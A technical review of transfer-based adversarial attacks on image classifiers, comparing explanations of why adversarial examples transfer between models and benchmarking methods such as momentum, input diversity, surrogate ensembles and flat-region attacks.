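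In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the non-robust features instead, by rebuilding the training images so that they mainly contained features used by an adversarially trained model. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on these images resisted attacks fairly well, while one trained on images rebuilt from an ordinary model's features had almost no resistance. Vulnerability therefore depends on the data, not only on the network or the training procedure.

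### Objections to the relabelling experiment

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the attack might also add small amounts of robust features. With random labels, a classifier could learn from even a slight trace of the target class. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy with the random labels, so leakage explains part of that result. With the fixed rule it reached only 6.81%, worse than guessing, because the robust features pointed to the wrong class. Goh compared the 23.5% with a total accuracy of 88%, but that matches the figure for Restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%, so leakage may explain a larger share than Goh's comparison implies. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had created the fixed-rule set with this problem in mind, and Goh agreed that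 its result is better supported.

The definition of a useful non-robust feature is also too broad. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh showed that it includes a combination of a robust, useful pattern and a fragile, useless one. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this, but pointed out that an attack on such a feature would flip only the useless part. If the attacks had changed only features of this kind, a classifier trained on the fixed-rule images would have learned nothing that helps with real photographs.

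The objection that bears most directly on transfer came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who built adversarial examples designed not to transfer. The attack lowers this loss:

$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

The new attack pushes the attacked network $f$ towards the target class $t$ while keeping ten other networks $f_i$ on the true class $y$. All the networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different random initializations. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the ordinary attack made the attacked network predict the target class 99.6% of the time, and the new attack 98.6%. On a freshly trained ResNet-18 that neither attack had used, the rates were 52.1% for the ordinary attack and 0.8% for the new one.

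Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment. A new classifier trained on ordinary adversarial examples scored 23.7% on correctly labelled images, while one trained on the non-transferring examples scored only 2.5%. Adversarial examples can therefore exploit quirks of a single network. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed otherwise, and that the result strengthens the link between transfer and useful features, since the classifier learned nothing from the examples that didn't transfer.

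The comparison is strong because the two attacks have the same budget and almost the same success on the original network. But Nakkiran's loss also strengthens the evidence for the true class. A classifier trained on pictures with extra "dog" evidence and the label "frog" will learn to call dogs frogs, and Nakkiran's classifier gave the shifted label to 75.9% of test images. The low score may therefore come partly from the added evidence for the true class, not only from a lack of useful features for the target class.

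Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a classifier can also learn from wrong labels on unaltered images, and described the relabelling result as a special case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues replied that a moderately accurate model might label a horse on a green background "frog", and a new model trained on that label would learn to associate green with frogs, which is often correct. They regard this and the relabelling result as the same process, in which one model's labels pass on its useful features to another. Since people can easily see a green background, Wallace's result supports the idea that models share predictive patterns, but not that those patterns must be invisible to people.

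*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that non-robust features useful to a model trained on labels are much less useful to models with a different training objective, such as matching two views of one picture or filling in hidden parts of it. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between models with different objectives. The shared patterns seem to depend on the training objective as well as the photographs.

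### Same mistakes and different mistakes

Nakkiran's 52.1% result shows that a target class can carry over between two networks of the same design. *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2021) examines whether wrong predictions carry over across many pairs of models. The paper uses "same mistake" for cases where the surrogate and the victim predict the same wrong class, and "different mistake" for cases where they predict different wrong classes. For example, if the surrogate classifies an altered image of a cat as a dog, a victim that also predicts "dog" makes the same mistake, while one that predicts "frog" makes a different mistake.

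The experiments used three image datasets with ten classes each, and counted only images that both the surrogate and the victim had classified correctly and whose altered versions fooled the surrogate. To vary the similarity between models, they compared different architectures, networks of one architecture with the same or different starting weights, and versions of the surrogate saved partway through training. When an altered image also fooled the victim, the victim usually chose the same wrong class as the surrogate. Across victims, the rate of these shared mistakes had a correlation above 0.99 with the total fooling rate.

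That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because same mistakes make up most of the total, so the two figures almost have to move together. Waseda and colleagues also ran a better test, using the method of Tramèr and colleagues to measure the distance between the two models' decision boundaries along the surrogate's gradient. The closer the boundaries were, the more often the models made the same mistake, with correlations stronger than −0.90.

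Their most detailed counts come from a targeted attack on VGG-16 using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with a randomly chosen target class. The perturbations had an ℓ2 norm of at most 1.0, or about 5/255 per pixel value. They made one set of examples on ResNet-18 alone and another on ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 together.

| Outcome | Made on ResNet-18 | Made on both |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 not fooled | 414 | 1,988 |
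| ResNet-18 fooled, VGG-16 correct | 3,910 | 1,954 |
| Both fooled, different wrong classes | 250 | 216 |
| Both fooled, same wrong class | 426 | 842 |

Of the 676 examples made on ResNet-18 alone that fooled VGG-16, 426 (63%) produced the same wrong class in both models. Random choice among the nine wrong classes would have given about 11%, so a negative class does tend to carry over when an example transfers. But most examples didn't transfer, and those 426 are only 8.5% of the 5,000 images. Making the examples on both ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 almost doubled that share to 16.8%, even though these examples fooled ResNet-18 less often. These counts may slightly overstate targeted success, because the wrong class the models share need not be the target class.

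Even very similar models still made different mistakes. On STL-10, a collection of larger photographs, a one-step targeted attack produced different mistakes at a rate of about 20% between networks with the same architecture and starting weights. On CIFAR-10, larger changes to the images led models to make the same mistake more often, but the share of different mistakes stayed level or rose, so an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer can't rely on larger changes to remove the disagreement.

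Models can agree fairly easily when there are only ten unrelated classes. The supplement to the conference version, *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2023), therefore also reports tests on 100 types of aircraft. Untargeted attacks from ResNet-18 on VGG-16 still often caused both models to make the same mistake. When the models disagreed after a one-step attack, they often chose different aircraft from the same manufacturer. When attacks used random target classes, only 6.0% to 9.8% of the mistakes were the same, compared with about 1% by chance.

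Visual similarity may explain much of this gap. An untargeted attack tends to push an image towards a class that already resembles it, and a victim model that misclassifies the image is likely to pick a similar class anyway. The targeted result is therefore better evidence that the attack itself causes both models to predict the same class. It also suggests that guidance towards a distant negative class will transfer less reliably than guidance towards a similar one.

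### Why two models choose different wrong classes

Waseda and colleagues propose that an adversarial example can contain features of several negative classes, which models weight differently. A simplified model in their supplement shows how weighting can decide whether an attack transfers. Suppose 1,000 features each carry weak evidence for the true class. Classifier A gives them weights that rise steadily from 1 to 1,000, and classifier B gives them the same weights in reverse order. Both are more than 99% accurate if each feature is informative enough. An attacker then reverses the evidence in the first 500 features. Classifier A gives those features little weight, so it keeps about half of its original evidence and stays more than 90% accurate. Classifier B relies on them heavily, and its accuracy falls below 10%.

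To look for features of two classes in real images, Waseda and colleagues attacked two models at once, with a separate random target class for each:

$$\min_{x'} \; L(F_1(x'), t_1) + L(F_2(x'), t_2)$$

On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, more than 90% of the altered images made both models give their assigned wrong answers. The researchers then followed the method of Ilyas and colleagues and trained new classifiers on the altered images, labelled with $t_1$ in one training set and $t_2$ in another. If classifiers trained on each set do well on ordinary photographs, the altered images must contain useful features of both classes.

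Most of the results support this. New classifiers trained on images made to fool two ResNet-18 networks with the same starting weights scored 50.1% to 59.2% on CIFAR-10, whichever labels they learned from. One exception came from images made to fool ResNet-18 and VGG-16. A new VGG-16 trained on these images with VGG-16's target classes as labels scored 71.0%, but a new ResNet-18 trained on the same images and labels scored 10.2%, no better than guessing. This failure may fit the broader idea that architectures use features differently, but it weakens the claim that both sets of features are generally useful. Waseda and colleagues do not claim that features explain every mistake.

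### Small and smooth surrogates

An attacker can choose the surrogate, so it matters which of its properties help examples transfer. Wu and colleagues compared surrogates of different sizes and accuracies against VGG-19 on ImageNet, leaving out other VGG networks so that similar architecture would not affect the result. The best surrogates had few parameters and a low error rate. On MNIST digits, one-step examples made on a network with two hidden layers fooled a network with four layers 48.3% of the time, compared with 29.0% for examples made on a network with eight. On CIFAR-10, examples made on ResNet-20 fooled DenseNet 71.6% of the time, compared with 40.3% for those made on ResNet-56, although deeper surrogates did slightly better in some other pairings.

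Such networks differ in more than depth, and results for particular architectures conflict. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models in all 306 combinations and found that VGG-16 and VGG-19 made the most transferable examples in both targeted and untargeted attacks. But in Wu and colleagues' tests, VGG networks were among the worst surrogates for other architectures. Their VGG networks used batch normalisation, which rescales values between layers. This may matter, but neither study isolates its effect. In the MNIST test, the best surrogate was a network with no hidden layers, which is in effect a linear classifier. Charles and colleagues found the opposite with linear support vector machines.

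Wu and colleagues' smoothing experiment gives clearer evidence because it keeps the surrogate fixed and changes only how the attack uses it. At each step they averaged the gradient over copies of the image with random noise $\xi$ added:

$$G = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_x J(x + \xi_i)$$

Averaging removes local irregularities in the surrogate's loss. Averaging over more copies steadily raised the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the victim's, and transfer rose too. With a budget of 15/255, the success rate rose from 50.1% to 80.6% with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate and ResNet-152 as the victim, and from 24.1% to 49.2% with VGG-13 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the victim.

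Both attacks computed 100 gradients per image, but the plain attack used them for 100 small steps, while the smoothed one took five larger steps with 20 noisy copies each. The smoothed attack's gain is unlikely to come from taking fewer steps, even though extra steps sometimes fit an example too closely to its surrogate. In another test, from DenseNet-121 to VGG-13, cutting the plain attack from 100 steps to five lowered its success rate from 62.2% to 58.7%, while the smoothed attack reached 82.2%.

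Smoothing also helped targeted attacks transfer. With ResNet-101 and DenseNet-121 as surrogates and a perturbation budget of 20/255, it raised the share of images for which ResNet-152 ranked the target class in its top five from 28.1% to 56.8%. For VGG-13, the share rose from 7.7% to 23.6%. Wu and colleagues used this lenient measure because top-one success was very low. Smoothing did little when the surrogate was LeNet, which had only 76.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, probably because LeNet's decision boundary differed too much from those of better models.

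### Adversarially trained surrogates

Adversarial training, which is meant to protect a model, can also make it a better surrogate. *Defense That Attacks* tests four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as victims, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The attack was untargeted and used a budget of 16/255 on 2,000 ImageNet images. The table gives the victims' average accuracy on the altered images, so a lower figure means better transfer.

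| Surrogate | Ordinary victims | Adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

On unaltered images, the ordinary victims averaged 78.3% accuracy and the adversarially trained ones 64.3%. Adversarially training the surrogate therefore made a modest difference against ordinary victims and a very large one against adversarially trained victims. The adversarially trained surrogate was better in all 32 pairings with adversarially trained victims and in 27 of the 32 with ordinary ones. Most of the exceptions involved closely related architectures. For example, adversarial examples made on the ordinary DenseNet-121 reduced the ordinary DenseNet-201 to 8.5% accuracy, while those made on the adversarially trained DenseNet-121 reduced it to 12.0%.

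To explain the advantage, the researchers used integrated gradients, which score how much each pixel value contributes to a model's answer. The method averages the gradient over copies of the image that run from nearly black to full brightness, then multiplies the average by the pixel value:

$$IG_i = x_i \cdot \frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20}\frac{\partial f\left(\frac{k}{20}x\right)}{\partial x_i}$$

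For a picture of an ostrich, the adversarially trained DenseNet-121 gave high scores to the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version gave them to feather texture and patches of background. The proposed explanation is that adversarially trained models rely on parts of the object that many models recognise, so an attack on those parts fools many models. The evidence is a handful of example images, not a measurement across the test set, and the attack in the experiment also uses integrated gradients.

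The ordinary and adversarially trained models may also differ in other details of training, because the ordinary ones came with published weights while the researchers trained the adversarial versions themselves. The perturbation budget was only 2/255 in training but 16/255 in the attack, and none of these victims could be expected to resist such a large change. The attack was untargeted, so the results don't show whether adversarially trained surrogates help a chosen negative class transfer.

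*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) had already found that examples made on adversarially trained models transferred better to ordinary victim models, but that the benefit shrank when the training budget became too large. Examples made on a slightly robust surrogate may therefore transfer better than those made on an ordinary or a very robust one.

### Changing pixels and changing internal representations

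All of these attacks change pixels. An attacker could also change a surrogate's internal representation, the list of numbers one layer passes to the next, and apply the same change inside the victim. This is impractical against a closed system, but it tests whether models only respond to images similarly or also encode them similarly.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* works out how badly an internal attack transfers between two networks that compute the same function, when one stores its internal representation in a rotated form. Let $w$ be the weights that turn the first network's representation into a score, and let $Q$ be a random rotation. The most efficient internal attack on the first network has this fraction of its effect on the second:

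$$R = \frac{w \cdot (Qw)}{\|w\|^2}$$

$R$ is the cosine of the angle between $w$ and its rotated copy. It is as likely to be negative as positive, and its average magnitude is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ in a representation with $H$ dimensions. With 512 dimensions, the internal attack would typically have only 3.5% of its original effect, and half the time it would push the second network in the wrong direction.

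The researchers tested this with ten ResNet-18 networks that differed only in random seed and scored about 95% on CIFAR-10. They took 20 images of one class and searched for a single change that would make a network assign all of them to one chosen negative class. Changes to pixels succeeded about as often on other networks as on the attacked network, or slightly less often. Changes to an internal layer succeeded far less often on other networks, although those at the first layer sometimes transferred. Attacking up to seven networks together did not seem to improve transfer.

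Here too, a negative class carried over, but under favourable conditions. All the networks had the same architecture and training data, and the limits on each change ranged from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, even the smallest limit was about 64/255, four times the usual 16/255. Changes that large could include visible parts of the target class. The comparison with internal changes is still informative, because the internal changes failed to transfer even between such similar networks.

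### Shared architecture, pretraining and data

Most experiments vary the architecture, the training data or the initial weights, but seldom all three in a way that separates their effects. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) separates them using 60 classifiers that label a face image as real or manipulated. There is one classifier for each combination of six architectures, initial weights from pretraining on either ImageNet or face recognition, and five sets of manipulated images. This gives 3,540 surrogate-victim pairs.

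They made adversarial examples from 2,000 manipulated images with a budget of 8/255, using two attacks. AutoAttack is a standard bundle of attack methods, and CW-EOT looks for a change that still works after small random rotations, shifts, rescaling and noise. For each property, they compared pairs that shared it with pairs that did not, holding the other properties fixed. The table gives the increase in attack success rate, in percentage points.

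| What surrogate and victim shared | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Same network design | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Same kind of pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Same training data | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Same broad family only (convolutional or transformer) | 3.73 | 7.12 |

All eight increases were statistically significant, but their order depends on the attack. Similarity between two models is therefore not a single number that predicts how well every attack will transfer. CW-EOT also transferred better overall, averaging 19.52% against 7.21% for the other attack. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding about noise, although the two attacks also differ in other ways.

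The effect of pretraining is the most surprising of these. Most of the comparisons that show it are between models with different network designs, which cannot share starting weights, so the similarity probably comes from the pretraining images or task. An attacker who knows that a victim model began with ImageNet pretraining could exploit this even without knowing the model's design or final training data.

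Mamede and colleagues trained each of the 60 detectors only once, so the results do not show how much transfer varies between repeated training runs. Deepfake detection also has only two classes, and every successful attack makes a detector classify a manipulated face as real. The study therefore cannot show which of several negative classes a victim model would predict.

### How the results compare with the theories

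Theory and evidence agree best in the smoothing experiment. Demontis and colleagues predicted that transfer would depend on gradient alignment and a stable surrogate loss, and averaging over noise improved both alignment and transfer.

Examples transferred best between pairs of adversarially trained models, which fits the bounds that Yang and colleagues derived. In those bounds, smoothness limits transfer only when the models' gradients are poorly aligned. Adversarial training tends to make models smoother, but it also seems to make their gradients more alike.

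Tramèr and colleagues had to add pixels to the data to prevent transfer, but Nakkiran prevented it by changing only the attack. A network can have both weaknesses it shares with other networks and weaknesses of its own, and the attack determines which of them an example exploits. A theory based only on the source and target models would leave out the attack's role, which the deepfake results also suggest is important.

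The theories are weakest at explaining which wrong class a network chooses. Stevinson and colleagues' account of superposition predicts that networks trained on the same data will arrange their classes similarly, and so will often make the same mistake. Waseda and colleagues found that networks do often make the same mistake. But the arrangements are not identical, and when two negative classes have nearly equal scores, a small difference in arrangement could change which one a network chooses. That might explain the different mistakes made by networks with the same starting weights, but neither study both measured the arrangement of classes and counted mistakes in the same photograph classifiers.

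## General methods for raising transfer, compared under equal conditions

*Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains many attack methods by comparing making an adversarial example to training a network. A trained network has to classify images it has never seen, just as a transferred example has to fool a victim model that wasn't used to make it. A network can overfit to details found only in its training images, and an adversarial example can similarly overfit to quirks of the surrogate model.

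Most general methods for raising transfer borrow techniques that reduce overfitting in model training. Wang and colleagues sort more than a hundred attacks into six families. One family trains a network to generate the changes to the image. The others mostly keep the iterative attack and alter one part of it: the gradient, the image fed to the surrogate, the loss, the surrogate itself or the number of surrogates.

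### Momentum

The plain iterated attack uses only the gradient at the current image, so a pixel value may move up at one step and back down at the next. A momentum attack keeps a running total $g$ of past gradients and follows its sign:

$$g^{t+1} = \mu g^t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x^t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x^t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g^{t+1})\right)$$

Dividing by the sum of the gradient's absolute values gives every step the same weight. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how fast old gradients fade, and at the common value of 1 they do not fade. Suppose the scaled gradients for one pixel value over four steps are 3, −1, 3 and −1. The plain attack moves the value up, down, up and down, so it ends where it began. The running totals are 3, 2, 5 and 4, so the momentum attack moves it up four times.

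In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, momentum raised the success rate of adversarial examples made on ResNet-50 from 17.7% to 37.4% on Inception-v3 and from 7.5% to 14.5% on ViT. Momentum does not remove overfitting, though. Zhao and colleagues plotted transfer against the number of steps and found that the success of momentum attacks peaked within ten steps and could then fall.

Some variants also look ahead by computing the gradient slightly further along the current direction. Zhao and colleagues found that looking ahead with only the latest gradient worked better than using many earlier ones. The difference was clearest in targeted attacks, where the latest-gradient variant eventually reached an average of 9.4%, while plain momentum never reached 3%.

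### Random transformations of the image

Data augmentation trains a network on shifted, resized or otherwise altered copies of each image, so that it cannot rely on exact pixel positions. An attacker can do the same by averaging the gradient over $m$ transformed copies:

$$g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_x J(T_i(x^t), y)$$

Each $T_i$ is a random transformation that should leave the image's class unchanged. The best-known method, diverse inputs (DI), resizes the image and pads it back to its original size. With a resize rate of 0.9, a side of 224 pixels shrinks to about 202, and the padding puts the smaller image in a random position. Changes that work only at one alignment with the surrogate's filters tend to cancel in the average.

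Other methods shift the image, rescale its brightness or add noise. Admix blends in a faint picture from another class, which makes it a simple form of negative-class guidance. Whether the blending helps depends on the comparison. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Admix fooled Inception-v3 67.7% of the time, compared with 57.1% for DI. The order reversed when Zhao and colleagues gave every method five copies of the image per step and used only each method's core technique, with 53.4% for Admix and 69.8% for DI.

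The number of copies is a likely reason for the reversal. Zhao and colleagues point out that the original tests of later methods often gave those methods several copies but gave DI only one. In one comparison, a noise-based method with 20 copies beat single-copy DI by 68.62% to 65.38%, but DI with 20 copies reached 76.46%. Admix also lowered the surrogate's logit for the original prediction, so it may obscure the image's class more than the method assumes. Under equal conditions, there is little evidence that adding faint pictures of negative classes helps an untargeted attack more than simple resizing does.

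### Several surrogates at once

A change that fools several different networks is less likely to depend on the quirks of one. The attacker can average the surrogates' probabilities, as Liu and colleagues did, or average their losses or their logits. With $K$ surrogates whose logits are $z_1$ to $z_K$, averaging the logits gives the loss

$$J(x, y) = -\log\, \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k(x)\right)_y$$

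An attack on several surrogates can average their losses, probabilities or logits, and the choice affects which surrogate the attack concentrates on. Suppose the true class still has a probability of 90% on surrogate A but only 1% on surrogate B. The gradient of the averaged loss pushes down B's true-class logit about ten times as hard as A's, even though the example already fools B. Averaging the probabilities instead pushes down A's logit about nine times as hard as B's, and averaging the logits pushes down both equally.

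Wang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 together and tested the resulting examples on four vision transformers. The success rate averaged 54.4%, compared with 22.8% for the same momentum attack on ResNet-50 alone. They conclude that adaptive weights work better than equal weights, but their figures hardly support this. The best adaptive method averaged 67.1% across all models, compared with 66.8% for equal weights, and three other adaptive methods did worse than equal weights.

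More Bayesian Attack (MBA) produced a larger gain, raising average success on the transformers to 71.0%. It fine-tunes a surrogate once, samples many slightly different versions of it and attacks them together.

### Flat regions of the loss

An adversarial example may sit on a narrow peak of the surrogate's loss, and the victim's loss is unlikely to peak at exactly the same point. Suppose the surrogate's loss is 10 at one adversarial example but falls to 2 a small distance away, while at another it is 8 and stays at 7 or above within that distance. If the victim's loss resembles a slightly shifted copy of the surrogate's, the second example is more likely to transfer. Demontis and colleagues similarly argue that a stable surrogate loss helps transfer.

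Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) looks for the second kind of example by adding an opponent to the search:

$$\max_{x^{adv}} \; \min_{\|n\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_n} J(x^{adv} + n,\, y)$$

At each step, RAP first looks for the small change $n$ that lowers the loss most. It then computes the gradient at that weakened image and uses it to update the adversarial example. The loss at the weakened image can stay high only if the loss is high throughout the neighbourhood of the adversarial example. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, RAP raised the success rate from 57.9% with plain momentum to 87.8% on VGG-16, but only from 14.5% to 23.8% on ViT.

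A newer method, from Long, Tian and colleagues' *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Negative Hessian Trace Regularization* (2025), measures flatness through curvature. It uses the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the pixel values. The Hessian's trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, adds up the curvature along every pixel axis. At the top of a peak the loss curves downward, so the trace is negative, and a sharper peak has a more negative trace. "Negative" here refers to the sign of a number, not to negative classes.

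An attacker who simply minimised the trace would end up on the sharpest peaks. Long and colleagues therefore add the trace to the loss as a reward, so that a strongly negative trace counts against an example. Computing the full Hessian would be far too expensive for an image, so they estimate the curvature along one direction $v$ from three nearby losses:

$$v^\top H v \approx \frac{J(x+hv) + J(x-hv) - 2J(x)}{h^2}$$

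Here $h$ is a small distance. Adding this to the loss and collecting terms gives the quantity that the attack maximises:

$$\delta\, J(x') + \frac{1-\delta}{2}\left(J(x'+hv) + J(x'-hv)\right)$$

The formula is a weighted average of the loss at a point $x'$ and at one point on each side of it. With the recommended $\delta$ of 0.3, $x'$ has a weight of 30% and each side point has 35%. The attack averages the gradient of this formula over 20 random points $x'$ around the current image and then applies momentum.

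With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, the new method had an average success rate of 69.7% on five victims. Penalised gradient norm (PGN), another method that searches for flat regions, reached 64.1%, RAP 53.8% and plain momentum 31.2%. The estimated negative trace had an average size of 5.2 for the new method, 9.3 for PGN and 12.5 for RAP, so flatter examples transferred better across these three methods.

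That is suggestive evidence, but the new method directly rewards a low value of the quantity Long and colleagues then measured. They describe the method as suppressing curvature in all directions, although $v$ is always the gradient direction. Some of the gain may also come from averaging over 20 random points, which resembles Wu and colleagues' smoothing.

The method also takes much more computation than plain momentum. It computes three gradients at each of 20 points, which makes 60 per step and 600 over ten steps, compared with ten for momentum. Its running time is closer to those of the other flat-region methods: it took 33.3 seconds for ten images on one graphics card, compared with 21.1 for PGN and about 55.5 for RAP.

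### Disrupting intermediate features

The final layer of a classifier is tied to its own way of separating the classes, while earlier layers detect shapes and textures that many networks use. Feature-level attacks therefore replace the cross-entropy loss with a distance between internal representations:

$$\max_{x^{adv}} \; d\left(f_l(x^{adv}),\, f_l(x)\right)$$

Here $f_l(x)$ is the output of layer $l$, and the attack pushes it as far as possible from its value for the original image. This treats all features alike, including those that hardly affect the classification. The feature importance-aware attack (FIA) weights each feature by its importance. It masks random parts of the image, computes how strongly each feature supports the true class in each masked copy, and averages the results, so features that matter in only one masked copy get little weight. FIA then lowers the weighted sum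 of the features.

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Zhao and colleagues found that FIA fooled Inception-v3 88.4% of the time, against 43.6% for the plain iterated attack. An older method using only an unweighted feature distance scored 43.5%. The middle layers worked best and the last layer worked much worse, which fits the idea that late features are more specific to one model.

Moving an image's features away from their original values does not steer them towards any particular class. BFA, the best feature-level method in Wang and colleagues' untargeted tests, fooled the seven undefended victim models 80.7% of the time on average, but its success rate in the targeted tests was only 3.7%.

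### Results of the 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues tested all of these families on the same 1,000 images and with the same budget of 16/255 as in their one-step and iterated tests, mostly with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Untargeted attacks again took ten steps, while targeted attacks took 300. The test models were four convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defences, including an adversarially trained network and DiffPure, which cleans an image with a diffusion model before classification.

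Their published averages include the surrogates, which inflates the figures for attacks that use several surrogates. The table averages their untargeted results over only the transformers and the defences, none of which served as surrogates in these tests.

| Method | How it works | Four transformers | Five defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterated attack | Current gradient only | 12.3% | 24.6% |
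| Momentum | Running total of gradients | 22.8% | 31.5% |
| DI | Random resizing and padding | 40.5% | 38.1% |
| MBA | Many versions of a fine-tuned surrogate | 71.0% | 56.6% |
| BFA | Disruption of features | 73.5% | 52.3% |
| MEF | Search for flat regions | 81.6% | 60.3% |
| DRA | Fine-tuned surrogate | 82.0% | 82.3% |
| OPS | Combined transformations and random changes | 94.8% | 82.0% |

Attacks have improved since the first momentum attacks by more than the settings alone could explain. OPS examples made on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, fooled ViT 90.6% of the time, even though ViT has a different architecture. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of the training data more closely, and it did about as well as OPS against the defences. The defence figures include images that the models misclassify without any attack, so an attack that has no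 effect still scores well above zero.

Targeted attacks were far less uniform. The next table gives averages over the seven undefended victims and the five defences.

| Targeted attack | Seven undefended victims | Five defences |
|---|---|---|
| L2T | 77.6% | 18.5% |
| Everywhere Attack | 54.0% | 11.8% |
| Clean feature mixup | 47.6% | 11.1% |
| OPS | 23.7% | 47.9% |
| BFA | 3.7% | 0.9% |

L2T learns which combination of image transformations to apply at each step. It was not designed for targeted attacks, and Wang and colleagues included it only for reference. They conclude that methods built for targeted attacks generally do better, and they name Everywhere Attack, which attacks many regions of the image at once, as the best of these. But L2T beat Everywhere Attack on all seven undefended victim models. Negative-class guidance therefore has to outperform a strong general method as well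 as plain momentum.

L2T's success rate was 86.8% against HGD, a denoising network, but never exceeded 3% against the other four defences. OPS, by contrast, reached 45.2% against the adversarially trained model, more than twice its 19.7% on undefended VGG-16. This is surprising because adversarial training is supposed to make such attacks harder, and the paper does not explain the result.

### When resizing weakens an attack

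In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) show that whether DI helps depends on how the surrogate was trained. Many newer attacks include DI by default, on the assumption that more varied inputs always help. Jiang and Chen made adversarial examples from 1,000 ImageNet images on two ResNet-50 networks, with a budget of 16/255 and ten momentum steps, and tested them on four ordinary victim models.

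| Surrogate | Without DI | With DI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 44.0% | 58.6% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 65.7% |

As Jiang and Chen applied DI more often, the success rate rose with the ordinary surrogate and fell with the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained surrogate still did better, but using DI on both cut its lead from 32.0 points to 7.1.

Even weak adversarial training can reverse the effect of DI. Jiang and Chen compared ResNet-50 surrogates that differed only in their adversarial training budget, with the transformer Swin-B as the victim. DI raised attack success by 13.0 points for the ordinary surrogate but lowered it by 5.5 points for one trained with a budget of just 0.5/255. The loss was largest, at 12.5 points, for a budget of 2/255. Against a second victim, DI caused a clear loss only at budgets of 2/255 and above.

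Their explanation rests on how noisy the surrogate's gradient is. They measure this by adding tiny random changes $\xi_k$ to an image and averaging the cosine between the original gradient and the new ones:

$$\mathrm{LGC}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \cos\left(\nabla_x J(x, y),\; \nabla_x J(x+\xi_k, y)\right)$$

This local gradient consistency was about 0.64 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.98 for the adversarially trained one. Averaging over transformed copies removes noise, but it also turns the gradient away from its original direction. For an ordinary surrogate, removing the noise helps more than the change in direction hurts. An adversarially trained surrogate has little noise to remove, so averaging mostly hurts.

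Direct measurements support much of this account. Jiang and Chen averaged 20 transformed gradients and found that the variance of the average was about 6% of a single ordinary gradient's for the ordinary ResNet-50, but 138% for the adversarially trained one. DI displaced the two models' gradients by nearly the same amount. When tested separately, resizing and shifting both helped on ordinary surrogates, but on adversarially trained ones resizing lowered transfer by 9.7 points and shifting by 2.3.

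Gradient noise cannot be the whole explanation. A ResNet-50 surrogate adversarially trained with a budget of 8/255 had a noisy gradient, and averaging reduced the noise as much as it did in ordinary models, but DI still lowered the surrogate's success by 6.6 points.

Jiang and Chen used the measure in a rule that switches DI off when the consistency exceeds 0.92. They fixed the threshold and recorded their predictions before testing seven new ImageNet surrogates, and the rule correctly predicted whether DI would raise or lower success for all seven. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, it was right for only three of seven, but there DI changed success by at most 1.5 points. Across 27 combinations of model and dataset, the rule was right 21 times, no more often than a guess based on whether the surrogate was adversarially trained. In practice, the rule is useful for downloaded models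 whose training history is unknown.

The effect also matters to defenders, who will overestimate a model's resistance if they test it with an adversarially trained surrogate and leave DI on.

### Why published rankings disagree

The ranking of attacks can change with the number of steps. Zhao and colleagues ran each attack long enough to converge, because attacks outside the momentum family often need many more than ten steps. In their tests, FIA beat DI on Inception-v3 by 88.4% to 69.8%. In Wang and colleagues' ten-step tests, DI beat FIA by 57.1% to 40.2%. Both studies used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, but they differed in other details, such as the number of copies for DI, so the step count may not explain the whole reversal. Still, using the same step count for every attack can favor some over others, and Zhao and colleagues recommend plotting success against steps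 for each attack.

The number of steps is also a poor measure of computation when one attack computes a single gradient per step and another computes 60. Wang and colleagues ask researchers to report how much computation their attacks use, but they don't describe a common limit on the number of gradients in their own benchmark. Their comparison shows which attacks succeed under each method's own settings, but not which work best with equal computation.

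The same attack can give different results in different software. Jiang and Chen ran a momentum attack from the adversarially trained ResNet-50 to Swin-B in two code libraries. It succeeded 68.6% of the time in one and 42.2% in the other, because the libraries differ in their default number of steps, step size and image preparation. This 26.4-point gap is larger than many of the improvements papers report for new methods.

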